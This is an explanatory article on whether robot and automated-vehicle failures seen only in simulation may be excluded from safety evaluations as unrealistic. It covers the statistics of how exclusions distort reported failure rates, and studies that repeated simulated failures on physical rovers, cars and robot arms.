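# When a robot failure seen only in simulation may be excluded from a safety evaluation as unrealistic

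## What a simulation-only failure is and why it might be set aside

Engineers test robots and automated vehicles in simulators as well as on physical machines. Simulated tests are cheap and harm nobody, and engineers can repeat them thousands of times with small changes. Some of these tests end in failure, such as a simulated car leaving its lane or a simulated robot driving into a wall. If nobody has seen the physical machine fail in the same way, the developer has to decide whether the failure counts in the safety evaluation, which is the set of tests and arguments supporting the claim that the machine is safe enough to use. Developers sometimes exclude such failures as unrealistic. Calling a failure unrealistic can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

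A team might be evaluating a warehouse robot that carries boxes from the shelves to a packing station. In one simulated run, a worker steps out from behind a shelf, and the robot brakes too late and hits her. The physical robot has driven around a test hall for months without touching anyone. One engineer says no worker would step out like that, and another thinks the simulated brakes are too weak. The safety report must give the number of collisions per thousand runs, so the team has to decide whether to count this one.

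The case is invented but closely resembles real work. In *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a wheeled logistics robot from the Spanish maker PAL Robotics in a simulated Amazon warehouse with two simulated workers. An AI model that processes both images and text generated the workers' errands and paths. After each run, it received the results and revised the paths to push the robot closer to breaking a requirement. On a route that passes close to boxes, the robot hit a person 8.0 times on average with this feedback and 0.7 times without it. All of these collisions happened in simulation, so PAL Robotics faces the warehouse team's question about each of them.

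### The basic terms

A scenario is the starting conditions and events of one simulated test. In the warehouse, it includes the shelf layout, the robot's load and route, and when and how fast the worker steps out. The requirement is the rule that the robot must not break. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on robot testing, gives the typical requirement that a restaurant robot shall not crash into people.

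The oracle is the check that marks a run as a pass or a failure. *SimFusion* (2026), a work on automated driving, uses an oracle with only those two outcomes and counts collisions, breaches of a minimum distance and critically short times to collision as failures. The choice of oracle matters because judging runs by the robot's average distance to the nearest object would give a different list of failures from judging them by contact. Wu and colleagues steered their search by average distance and counted collisions separately, with a measure that also identifies which party ran into the other. On one route the average distance fell by more than half, while the collision count rose only from 1.2 to 1.3.

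The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the maker says the robot will work. The usual definition, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes, comes from automated driving and includes "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" along with features of the road and traffic. The warehouse robot's domain might be indoors, on dry, level concrete, with the lights on and only trained staff in the aisles.

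The sim-to-real gap is the difference between simulated and physical behaviour under the same test. Chur and colleagues attribute it to friction, material deformation, sensor noise and other factors. In *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025), engineers at ANYbotics, a maker of legged robots, tried out a test generator and raised similar concerns about noise in perception, moving objects, and simulated obstacles with shapes far more regular than anything on an industrial site.

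A simulation-only failure is a violation of a safety requirement that testers have seen in a simulator but not yet on the physical robot. The term applies whatever the cause. A spurious failure is one caused by an invalid input, a simulator defect or a wrong verdict rather than by the robot under test. Excluding a failure means removing it from the count or argument that supports a safety claim. An exclusion rule is a written statement of which failures a team may exclude, on what evidence, and who decides. A false dismissal occurs when a team excludes a failure that the physical robot can produce.

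The warehouse collision is currently a simulation-only failure, and the team doesn't know whether it is spurious. The absence of collisions in the test hall is weaker evidence than it seems, because perhaps nobody there ever stepped out at that distance.

### What a failed test establishes

A failed test depends on both the robot and the environment it was tested in. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an aircraft autopilot that must reach a set altitude. If the test input points the nose downward, the aircraft fails to climb, but the autopilot may not be at fault.

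Write *e* for the scenario, *r* for the physical robot, *r′* for the model of that robot, and *M* for the simulator. The team has observed that the oracle returned "fail" on the run *M*(*e*, *r′*). It wants to know whether *r* would break the requirement in *e*. To get from the observation to the answer, the team needs four premises:

- the world can produce *e*;
- the requirement applies in *e*;
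- *M* computed the run as its makers intended, and the oracle judged it correctly;
- *r* would do in *e* what *r′* did.

If all four premises are true, the collision is a hazard of the physical robot. Rejecting that conclusion requires denying at least one premise, and each denial is a claim about the environment, the simulator (including its model of the robot) or the oracle. Denying a premise therefore does not show that the robot's software performed well.

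People use "unrealistic" for five different claims. Four of them contradict a premise: that the input is physically impossible, that the scenario lies outside the operational design domain, that the simulator or the oracle malfunctioned, or that the physical robot would behave differently. The fifth, that the event is possible but rare, contradicts none of the premises.

### What each claim would have to show

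The engineer may mean that the input is physically impossible, for example because the simulated worker crossed the aisle at 15 metres a second or came out through the back of a shelf. The team then needs a limit backed by evidence, such as measurements of how fast people run, and a logged value that exceeds it. It should also bring the value within the limit and run the test again. If the robot still hits a worker who crosses at 2 metres a second, the failure did not depend on the impossible speed and still counts. A test generator can prevent some of these arguments. Wu and colleagues let their simulated workers walk only between points that no obstacle blocks, but after talks with their industrial partners they still recommend a light expert check that each scenario is feasible.

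If the team claims that the scenario lies outside the operational design domain, it must produce the domain document as it stood before the test and point to the condition that the scenario breaks. For example, the person in the aisle may have been a visitor, when the domain allows only trained staff. The answer can depend on how the domain is written. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two ways of writing one under ASAM OpenODD, an industry specification. A restrictive domain excludes whatever it does not mention, and a permissive domain includes it. If the warehouse document does not mention visitors, the collision falls outside the domain only if the domain is restrictive.

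Conditions outside the design domain still exist. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines the design domain as a subset of the operational domain, the surroundings through which vehicles actually travel. The maker has declared that the robot is not for use around visitors, but visitors may still be there. The European Union's Machinery Regulation mentions risks from "any reasonably foreseeable misuse" alongside risks from intended use. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021), from the proposal for that regulation, describe such misuse as use that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". A visitor taking a short cut through an aisle surely qualifies. So the team would also have to show what keeps visitors out, or what the robot does when one gets in.

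Simulators and oracles do malfunction. The worker's model may have overlapped with the robot's at the start of the run, or the collision check may have fired when the robot brushed a box. For automated driving, *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats a collision with a road user who plausibly fails to give way as evidence about the vehicle, but not an emergency stop at a broken edge in the simulated map. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) audits the success checkers in three simulated benchmarks for robots that handle objects. In one of them, RoboTwin 2.0, the checkers passed some bad runs and failed some good ones, mainly because they read the value that the software had commanded for the gripper instead of the state of its fingers. A team that blames a malfunction should name the defect. It can test the claim fairly easily by repairing the defect, running the same scenario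 again, and seeing whether the failure goes away.

The claim that the physical robot would behave differently is harder to establish, because here the simulator works as intended but is too simple. The second engineer says the real brakes grip harder than the modelled ones. He may be right, but the simulator can also make the robot look safer than it is, since dusty concrete may be more slippery than the simulated floor. Showing that the simulator is inaccurate is therefore not enough. If the simulated robot needed another 30 centimetres to stop short of the worker, the team has to show, by measurements at that load and on that floor, that the physical robot stops at least 30 centimetres sooner. Without such measurements, the team may dismiss a real fault. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), a study of small drones, field tests reproduced four of six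 faults seen in simulation, though six is a very small sample. The other two came from differences between the simulator and the real world in how the drones handled virtual boundaries and emergency routines.

The remaining reason to set a failure aside is rarity. "No worker would step out like that" often means that few would. Suppose a worker does it once in a million aisle crossings. A fleet of 200 robots that each make 500 crossings a day will meet the situation about once every ten days. Such an estimate supports weighting the failure by how often the scenario arises. The estimate has to come from outside the test campaign, because search-based testing deliberately seeks out failures and so doesn't show how often they would occur in use. The rise from 0.7 to 8.0 collisions in the simulated warehouse reflects how strongly the generator was steered toward collisions, and it is not an estimate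 of the rate in real warehouses. Even a thorough search can miss rare cases. Wu and colleagues report that their guided method covered fewer rare but potentially critical cases, some of which unguided generation had found.

### Nejati's list and a longer one

In the keynote talk *Failures or False Alarms*, Nejati (2025), who works on software testing at the University of Ottawa, names two causes of spurious failures: invalid test inputs and flaky test outputs. A flaky test's verdict changes between runs with the same settings. Nejati considers both causes especially common in systems that use deep learning and in cyber-physical systems, where software controls a physical machine. Almost anything in such a machine's surroundings can act as an input, and its decisions may vary from run to run.

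The term "invalid input" covers two of the five claims. Jodat and colleagues call a failure spurious when the input violates the system's environment assumptions, meaning the conditions expected where the system operates. A worker walking through a shelf and a visitor entering a staff aisle both violate those assumptions, but only the second could happen. The autopilot example could happen too, since a pilot can hold the nose down. Jodat and colleagues also treat a network system's failures as spurious when the traffic exceeds what any design could carry. The warehouse equivalent is a worker who steps out ten centimetres in front of a moving robot. That collision is realistic, but it reveals much more about the speed limit in that aisle than about the braking software.

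"Flaky output" covers only part of the malfunction claim. An oracle that checks the gripper command instead of the fingers can return the same wrong verdict on every run with a valid input, so it fits neither of Nejati's causes. Some flaky output also falls outside the malfunction claim. A verdict may change between runs because of the simulator's timing, but it may also change because the robot really does brake late one time in five, which is a fault in the robot. Nejati's list rightly omits rarity. It also has no separate entry for the sim-to-real gap, though one of Nejati's remedies is to make test results more consistent across simulators.

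Cui and colleagues use a finer set of labels. They separate valid failures from duplicates, from runs in which the simulator did not produce the requested conditions (for example, daytime traffic instead of a rainy night with a pedestrian), and from artefacts of the simulator, the map or the physics. They labelled 690 of 1,219 events from one simulation tool (57%) as artefacts. All the discarded events appear to have been hard braking rather than collisions, because the 230 collisions in the pool exactly match the number of valid failures, and the 989 cases of hard braking exactly match the artefacts and the remaining safety-critical events combined. When Cui and colleagues audited a sample of 141 events, the artefact labels held up completely, but the labels as a whole agreed in only 41% of cases, mainly because of disputes over what counts as a duplicate.

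### The cost of each mistake

Keeping false alarms in an evaluation wastes testing time. In the systems Jodat and colleagues study, a single test takes a long time, so each run spent on an impossible worker leaves less time for realistic ones. They also warn that a campaign with many spurious failures can inspire misplaced confidence in the testing method while teaching engineers little about the system's main functions. False alarms can also distort published rankings. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cites an analysis of the Carla Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving software in simulation, which found that the ranking counts many failures the tested vehicle did not cause and misses some kinds of accident that may happen on real roads. A team that treats every simulated collision as genuine may also make its robot so cautious that it blocks the aisles.

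Wrongly dismissing a failure hides a hazard, and dismissing a whole class of failures can hide many. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) cites a study of nine months of test failures in Google's Chromium browser project. If the developers had ignored every failure of a flaky test, a kind of test known for false alarms, they would have missed 76% of the true regression faults, which are defects introduced by changes to working code. The comparison with robot simulation is limited because the study covers browser software and because dismissing a whole class of failures is cruder than judging each one.

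*SimFusion* considers testing with both a crude simulator and a detailed one. It treats failures that appear only in the crude simulator as a waste of search effort, and failures that the crude simulator misses as the more serious problem. Even Jodat and colleagues, who want to set spurious failures aside, hold that invalid inputs call for safeguards, because human error or a faulty sensor can produce them.

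The warehouse team is also more likely to discover its mistake if it keeps a false alarm than if it drops a genuine failure. An engineer will investigate the false alarm and may well find the overlapping models. Dropping a genuine failure lowers the reported collision rate, and nobody has a reason to reopen the file until a robot hits someone.

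## How exclusions change a measured failure rate

A full test campaign may produce dozens of collisions like the one the warehouse team is debating. Reviewers will wrongly exclude some realistic collisions and keep some unrealistic ones. The resulting error in the reported failure rate depends mostly on quantities that the team cannot determine from its own results.

### What a review keeps and what it hides

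Suppose a campaign produces *f* simulated failures. Call a failure real if the physical robot would also break the requirement in that scenario, and for the arithmetic count all the others as spurious. Write *p* for the real share, which testers call the simulator's precision. The reviewers wrongly dismiss a real failure with probability *b* and wrongly keep a spurious one with probability *a*. On average, then:

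reported count = *f* [*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

hidden count = *f p b*

In a hypothetical evaluation, 10,000 runs produce 40 failures, half of them real (*p* = 0.5) and half spurious. Reviewers wrongly exclude 30% of the real failures (*b* = 0.3) and wrongly keep 10% of the spurious ones (*a* = 0.1). That leaves 14 real failures and 2 spurious ones, so the team reports 16 failures, or 1.6 per thousand runs, and omits six real failures. A real share near one half is plausible because field tests of small drones reproduced four of six simulated faults.

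The two kinds of mistake partly cancel. The reported 16 is only four short of the 20 real failures, because two false alarms offset two of the six missing real failures. If *a* were also 0.3, the team would report exactly 20 failures, of which 14 would be real. The rate would be right despite these mistakes, so an accurate total is weak evidence of good judgement. Engineers working from that list would try to fix six problems the robot doesn't have and leave six real ones unfixed.

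The team also cannot tell from its totals how many real failures it excluded. If *p* were 0.4, flawless reviewers would keep 16 of the 40 failures and exclude no real ones. If *p* were 0.8 and the reviewers dismissed half of the real failures, they would still keep 16, but they would exclude another 16 real ones. To tell these cases apart, someone has to re-examine the excluded failures. In the worked example, 6 of the 24 excluded failures are real. Re-examining five of the 24 at random, by a method that reliably recognises a real failure, would find at least one false dismissal about 80% of the time, and re-examining ten would do so 98% of the time.

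### Real failures among the passes

The other 9,960 runs passed, and reviewers ordinarily don't examine them. The physical robot might still have failed in some of those scenarios, because simulated brakes that grip too well prevent collisions that would happen in reality, just as brakes that are too weak cause collisions that would not. If the physical robot would have failed in only 0.2% of the passing runs, the evaluation has missed about 20 real failures.

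| Simulated result | Real failure | No real failure | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed, kept in the count | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Failed, excluded | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Passed | about 20 | about 9,940 | 9,960 |
| All runs | about 40 | about 9,960 | 10,000 |

The robot would really fail in about 40 of the 10,000 scenarios, but the team reports 16. Even if the reviewers made no errors, with *a* and *b* both at zero, the team would report 20, half the true number, because a review of only the simulated failures cannot add the ones the simulation missed. Reporting the raw 40 would have been closer, because the 20 spurious failures happen to offset the 20 missed ones.

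That exact match is a coincidence of the chosen numbers. More generally, let *N* be the number of runs and *m* the share of passes that conceal a real failure. The raw count is too low whenever the hidden failures, (*N* − *f*)*m*, outnumber the false alarms, *f*(1 − *p*), and even a correct exclusion then moves the result further from the truth. Passes outnumber failures here by 249 to 1, so a very small *m* is enough. This doesn't justify keeping known false alarms in the count, but a team that removes them without checking its passes for hidden failures biases the rate downwards.

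Excluding unrealistic runs only when they end in failure can make the measured failure rate too low. Suppose a faulty scenario generator lets the simulated worker walk through shelves in 4,000 of 10,000 runs. Reviewers notice the fault when such a run ends in a collision, and they exclude that collision. The impossible runs that ended well still count as successes. Only 6,000 runs tested anything that could happen, so a failure rate calculated over all 10,000 is 40% too low.

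Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a record-keeping method that treats both outcomes alike. Their example is a safety monitor in an automated vehicle, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. A rule fixed in advance, and independent of the monitor's own score, determines the right answer for every decision, including the uneventful ones. Interventions are hard to judge because a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that braking was necessary, so the analyst has to reconstruct from the logs what would have happened without it. In their illustrative log of 50,000 decisions, the analyst finds two needless interventions and two missed ones. A developer could check simulated passes the same way, or at least a random sample of them.

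### When the exclusions leave no failures

Exclusions matter most when they bring the count to zero. The usual calculation rests on a model that Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, also adopt. Testers draw each scenario at random, at the frequency with which it arises in use, and the robot fails each time with the same probability *θ*, independently of the other runs. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is then (1 − *θ*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *θ* at which that chance drops to 5%:

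(1 − *θ*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *θ* ≈ 3/*n*

If a robot completes 10,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. A robot with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such sets of 10,000 runs.

Now suppose the team had excluded one collision to reach zero, and somebody restores it. The bound becomes the value of *θ* at which the chance of seeing no failure or one failure is 5%:

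(1 − *θ*)ⁿ + *nθ*(1 − *θ*)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

With one failure counted in 10,000 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7 in 10,000, 58% higher than with none. To return to 3 in 10,000, the team would need about 5,800 more runs without another failure, for a total of about 15,800. This gives the team a strong incentive to judge a single collision unrealistic. If all six hidden failures from the worked example were counted, the bound would be nearly 12 in 10,000.

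When an evaluation reports zero failures, the upper bound on the failure rate also depends on how reviewers would have treated a real failure. If they dismiss each real failure with probability *b*, the bound after *n* runs rises from 3/*n* to 3/[*n*(1 − *b*)]. For 10,000 runs and *b* = 0.3, that is 4.3 in 10,000, even though nobody has shown any particular exclusion to be wrong. The bound must also be divided by the simulator's recall, which is the share of physical failures that it reproduces. A recall of one half would double the bound to 8.6 in 10,000. The 3/*n* bound therefore holds for the physical robot only if the simulator reproduces every real failure and the reviewers keep every one they see.

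### Lowest and highest estimates

A team that cannot settle each exclusion can report a range. In the worked example, the count is 16 failures (0.16% of runs) if the team accepts every exclusion and 40 (0.40%) if it accepts none. Allowing for chance variation between campaigns widens the range to between about 10 and about 52 failures, which are the 95% lower bound for a count of 16 and the 95% upper bound for a count of 40. The team can narrow the range by proving that individual exclusions are justified. If it identifies a simulator defect behind 12 of the 24 exclusions and those failures disappear when it repairs the defect, the highest count falls from 40 to 28.

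The range is useful mainly because it shows how much of the result depends on judgement. The true number could fall outside it. The upper figure leaves out any failures among the unreviewed passes, and if 0.5% of those passes were real failures, the true number would be about 70. The lower figure could be too high, because some of the 16 remaining failures may be spurious.

Both ends also treat every failure as equal, whether the robot brushed a sleeve or pinned someone against a shelf. Salako and Muhammad show that records that don't distinguish between kinds of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence can support, then calculates the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs and the data. In their driving example,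 the coarse records count the monitor's failures without separating needless interventions from missed ones. Counting every disputed case as a failure may therefore be less cautious than it looks if the count mixes different kinds of failure. However, Salako and Muhammad's analysis assumes that each label is correct, and a disputed exclusion produces doubtful labels.

### Correcting the average with paired trials

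There is a way to estimate the real rate without ruling on each failure. The team keeps all the simulated results and measures how far the simulator is off on average. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, built such a method for robot arms and named it SureSim. It starts from a large set of test environments, all of which the team runs in simulation. The team picks a small number *n* of them at random and runs those on the physical robot too. The estimate is:

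average of (real score − simulated score) over the *n* pairs + average simulated score over all runs

The technique, which statisticians call prediction-powered inference, combines a few trusted measurements with many predictions that are easy to produce. A pair in which the simulated robot failed and the physical one succeeded lowers the estimated failure rate, and the opposite result raises it. The correction therefore accounts for the simulator's misses as well as its false alarms, whereas a review of simulated failures can find only the false alarms.

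The method needs environments drawn independently from the conditions being evaluated, a random choice of which ones to repeat physically, and a score with known limits. If these conditions hold, the confidence interval is valid for any number of trials and any simulator, though a bad simulator makes it wider. A busy test team is most likely to break the second condition. If engineers repeat the failures that look most plausible, or the ones that are safest to stage, the correction no longer applies to the whole set.

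Badithela and colleagues tried the method on a Franka Panda arm that had to pick up and place about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items. One control program had learned only to put a tomato on a plate and did poorly on everything else. Across 60 pairs of physical and simulated trials, it averaged 0.246 on the physical arm and 0.188 in simulation, where 1 is complete success. It averaged 0.174 on a further 700 simulated objects. Adding the difference of 0.058 gives an estimated real score of about 0.23. The 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for physical trials alone, and the method reduced the number of physical trials needed by more than a quarter. The reduction was over 20% for π₀, a general-purpose robot model that the researchers had adapted to seven objects.

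The method's advantage disappeared in the case that most resembles a safety evaluation, where no version of it beat physical trials alone. π₀ scored 0.983 on the physical arm from three easy starting positions, so there was hardly any variation to predict. The correlation between real and simulated scores was about −0.05, and the paired differences varied more than the real scores did.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a close relative of this technique called control variates, in which the simulated scores get more weight the better they track the real ones. For *n* pairs, *k* extra simulated runs and a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the estimate is:

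(1/*n*) × [1 − *ρ*² *k*/(*k* + *n*)] × variance of the real measurements

The reduction in variance depends almost entirely on the correlation *ρ*. Luo and colleagues rebuilt 138 real driving events at intersections in a simulator and estimated the average closest distance to another vehicle. The correlation was above 0.9, and the variance fell by 82.9%. For speed control of a four-legged robot, the correlation was 0.07, and the variance fell by 0.3%. Badithela and colleagues object that the method's confidence intervals have no guarantee in small samples. In their own tests, with one simulator setting standing in for reality, the intervals contained the true value less often as the number of simulated runs grew.

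All such corrections are of limited use for safety because they concern an average. In the 10,000-run example, 20 spurious failures and 20 missed ones give an average difference of zero, so a paired correction would rightly leave the rate at 0.40%. It would not show that half of the simulated failures never happen in reality, or that half of the real ones never appear in simulation. An engineer therefore could not use it to find out whether a particular collision can happen.

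Rare failures may also be missing from the pairs. At a real failure rate of 0.4%, 60 physical trials contain no failure 79% of the time, and even 200 trials contain none 45% of the time. The interval will be wide, as it should be, but the trials may still include no example of a severe kind of failure. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that average performance may not fully capture safety-critical concerns, and they leave measures of the worst outcomes to later work. They also point out that real test data often over-represent "interesting" scenarios, which violates the assumption that scenarios are drawn at random.

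*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) argues that corrections of this kind work best when the simulator is already close to reality. It proposes weighting each physical trial by a "bet" informed by the simulators, so that a simulator can be wrong and still useful. It proves that this beats a plain average only when the weights reduce variance by more than the square of the bias they introduce. This method also estimates the mean, so it does not address the rare severe failure either.

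### Simulator accuracy and the failure probability per scenario

Zhao and colleagues use the probability that the vehicle fails in a scenario drawn at random from actual use. One can calculate this by dividing the operational design domain into classes of scenario, multiplying the failure probability in each class by how often the class arises, and adding the results. Suppose workers step out suddenly in 0.1% of aisle crossings, and the robot hits them in 20% of those cases. In all other crossings, it hits someone once in 10,000. The overall probability of a collision is about 3 in 10,000, and two thirds of it comes from the rare class. A team that excludes this class as unrealistic reports 1 in 10,000.

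Wrongly dismissing a failure also leaves the fault behind it unrepaired. Zhao and colleagues adapt an older model from software testing, in which one fault causes failures with probability *q* and engineers remove the fault completely once a test reveals it. After *t* random scenarios, the expected remaining failure probability is *q*(1 − *q*)ᵗ. With *q* at 1 in 1,000 and 1,000 tests, that is 0.37 in 1,000. If there is a 30% chance that reviewers dismiss every failure from this fault, it rises to 0.56 in 1,000. Zhao and colleagues use the model for a different purpose, to show that neither random testing nor testing by scenario class always leaves the safer vehicle. Testing by class does better when the class containing the fault makes up a smaller share of real use than of the test plan.

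Risk Estimation Fidelity is a proposed measure of simulator accuracy. A simulator meets it if the failure rate estimated from simulation is within a tolerance *ε* of the rate estimated from real tests, with a confidence of at least 1 − *α*. The two estimates can differ because of sampling error, which more runs reduce, and because of the simulator's bias, which only a better simulator can reduce.

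The paper illustrates the procedure with invented numbers. A vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). With a tolerance of two percentage points and a required confidence of 95%, the simulator fails because the calculated confidence is only 83%. Doubling the simulated runs raises this to 91%. A reconfigured simulator with 58 near misses in 2,000 runs passes, and 50,000 further runs put the simulated rate at 2.83%.

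It is less clear how much the pass improves the estimate of the real failure rate. In the conference version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues widen the simulated interval by the tolerance and get a 90% interval of roughly 0.7% to 5.0% for the real rate. The 500 road scenarios alone give about 2.1% to 4.7% by the same approximation, so the 50,000 simulated runs did not narrow the estimate. In another version, they omit the widened interval and call for separate evidence that the simulator's physical models are appropriate and that it was developed soundly. Agreement with one set of road results is also weaker evidence if the simulator was adjusted until it matched them.

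Safety-critical failures are far rarer than these near misses. For a real rate of 3 in 10,000, a useful tolerance might be 1 in 10,000. Even with a perfect simulator and unlimited simulated runs, the team would need around 115,000 physical scenarios to reach 95% confidence. With a realistic budget, the team will usually see no physical failures, and a simulator that also produces none will pass. Zhao and colleagues warn of this and regard failing the test as more informative than passing it. They add that the two rates can agree even when the underlying failures are very different, so a pass does not justify dismissing a particular collision.

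The measure also treats a simulated failure rate that is too high the same as one that is too low. Zhao and colleagues note that simulated failures that never occur on the road may be tolerable, whereas hazards the simulator misses are catastrophic, and they suggest adapting the definition to reflect this. For instance, the definition could limit only how far the simulated rate may fall below the real one.

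## Simulated failures repeated on physical machines

Paired trials can be used to check a single simulated failure, as well as to correct an average. A team sets up the same scenario for the physical machine. If the machine fails too, the failure is real. If it succeeds, the result is much less conclusive. Several research groups have repeated both simulated failures and simulated passes on physical machines and counted how often the physical and simulated results matched.

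### Noise patches on a small rover

The most recent of these comparisons, *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illarramendi and Arrieta, October 2026), used a Leo Rover, a small wheeled robot that follows a taped track. A neural network turns each camera image into speed and steering commands. The researchers added up to ten small circles of random noise to the images, covering less than 10% of the pixels, and used an evolutionary search to find the circles that changed the steering most. A run failed if the rover left the track.

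The search produced 600 of these perturbations. Sohail and colleagues chose 60 for the physical rover, half of which had driven the simulated rover off the track. They deliberately included both quick and slow failures, and both large and small disturbances. They ran each perturbation twice in the simulator and once on the physical rover, which gave 120 pairs of simulated and physical runs to compare.

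| Simulated result | Physical rover failed | Physical rover stayed on track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 58 | 3 | 61 |
| Passed | 28 | 31 | 59 |
| Total | 86 | 34 | 120 |

The physical rover failed in 58 of the 61 cases that failed in simulation (precision 0.95), so excluding one of them as unrealistic would almost always have been wrong. Simulated passes were much less reliable. The physical rover left the track in 28 of the 59 cases that passed in simulation (47%), and the simulator predicted only 58 of the 86 physical failures (recall 0.67).

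The 120 comparisons are not independent. Each physical run counts twice, so there were 60 physical results, of which 43 were failures. The three false alarms came from two or three perturbations. If two of the 30 simulated failures were false alarms, the 95% confidence interval for precision runs from 78% to 99%. Treating all 61 failed runs as independent narrows the interval to between 86% and 99%. Perturbations that caused early failures in simulation also tended to cause early failures on the rover, with a correlation of 0.617. The published p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ fits 58 independent pairs. Correcting for the double counting halves the number of pairs and raises the p-value to about 0.0004, which is far weaker but still strong evidence of a link.

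The physical rover's high failure rate also inflates the precision. Since 43 of the 60 perturbations made it fail, a person who predicted failure every time would have reached a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 1. The recall of 0.67 depends on picking equal numbers of simulated failures and passes. In the full set, typically about 70% of perturbations caused a simulated failure. With that mix and the same error rates, recall would be 0.82.

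The two tracks also differed. The simulated one was a large oval with long straights, and the physical one was U-shaped with tighter turns. Sohail and colleagues chose different shapes to see whether their method depended on the layout, but the difference makes the simulator harder to judge. A harder physical track produces failures that the simulator might have shown on a matching layout, which lowers recall. It can also make a false alarm look like a confirmed failure, which raises precision. The criteria for failure differed too. The simulated rover failed when it strayed too far from the centreline, and the physical one failed when both front wheels had crossed the line and the camera could no longer see it. A flat battery probably didn't cause the physical failures, because the rover had to complete two undisturbed laps after every recharge.

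### A full-size car and a model car

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, made a similar comparison with a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, an open-source driving program. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates halfway and walks on. They simulated 1,294 versions with different timings. About 2% failed, meaning the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. They then picked seven versions (two failures, three marginal passes and two comfortable passes) and ran them 23 times at a test site in California, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

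The two failing versions were unsafe in five of their eight track runs, and in one of those the car hit the dummy. The other five versions were safe in 14 of 15 runs. The 95% interval for the failing versions' rate of unsafe runs is wide, from 24% to 91%, and their eight runs cover only two sets of timings.

The individual runs are more useful than the percentages. One failing version ended in a collision on its first run, but on its fourth the car stayed more than six metres away. A team that ran it only once and got the fourth result would have seen no collision in a scenario where the car can hit people. In one of the marginal passes, the car came no closer than 5.85 metres in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on its first track run.

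Two runs of a test can also get the same verdict for different reasons. Before the collision, Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In the next run of the same test, it kept switching between yielding and overtaking. An engineer who fixed the detection fault and closed the case would have left the planning fault in place.

Such tests are labor-intensive. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. Some simulated failures were not tested on the track because the equipment could not easily stage them, so the transfer rate covers only failures that were easy to stage.

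Small cars make larger experiments affordable. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a 1:16 scale Donkey Car on an 11-metre track, along with a digital copy of both. Three neural network designs each drove single laps while software disturbed the camera images, producing 321 pairs of simulated and physical laps. In 285 of these pairs, the disturbance was an ordinary corruption such as blur, fog or a brightness change, at one of five strengths.

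Under these corruptions the car failed on 197 simulated laps and 206 physical ones. The totals are close, but individual outcomes differed in both directions. Based on the published counts, roughly nine in ten simulated failures also occurred physically, while the physical car failed in 25 of the 86 cases (29%) that passed in simulation. With changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation, the car failed on 38 of 45 physical laps, compared with 27 in simulation. With reduced image resolution, it failed less often physically (10 laps) than in simulation (15). An exclusion rule that treated all image corruptions alike would therefore make errors in both directions.

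Some of the disagreement may have causes other than the simulator. Stocco and colleagues trained one set of networks on simulated images and another on real ones, so the simulated and physical cars ran different software. They also ran only one lap per setting in each condition, which leaves no way to tell a stable difference from chance.

They did find a fairly low-effort way to choose which simulated passes to repeat. They ran each image through the network many times with random parts switched off and measured how much the steering command varied, which indicates how uncertain the network is. Repeating only the passes with above-median uncertainty would have taken 42 physical laps instead of 86 and caught 21 of the 25 failures.

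### The dispute over image perturbations

In 2017 and 2018, researchers disagreed about whether adversarial perturbations found on a computer matter for physical cameras. These are small changes to an image, calculated to make a network misread it. Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that they posed little danger to self-driving cars. They photographed altered stop signs and found that a pattern that fooled a detector from one position usually failed from others. A moving car sees a sign from many distances and angles, so it would probably read the sign correctly most of the time.

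Athalye and colleagues then changed the method, optimising each pattern to work on average across many simulated viewpoints and lighting conditions. This let them make printed objects that a classifier misread from most angles. The earlier patterns had failed in front of a camera because nobody had designed them to survive a change of view. Lu and colleagues' results were therefore good evidence about those patterns but not about adversarial perturbations in general. A robotics team can overgeneralise in the same way if it tries to reproduce one simulated failure on a physical robot, sees the robot work normally and dismisses every failure of that type.

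Later driving experiments partly support each side. In the remaining 36 pairs of laps, Stocco and colleagues added a single adversarial pattern to every frame to push the car to one side. The car failed on 32 simulated laps but only 22 physical ones, and each of the 22 had a matching simulated failure. Precision was therefore 69% overall, but it varied widely between networks. All 12 simulated failures recurred on the physical car for DAVE-2, 10 of 12 for Epoch, and none of 8 for Chauffeur.

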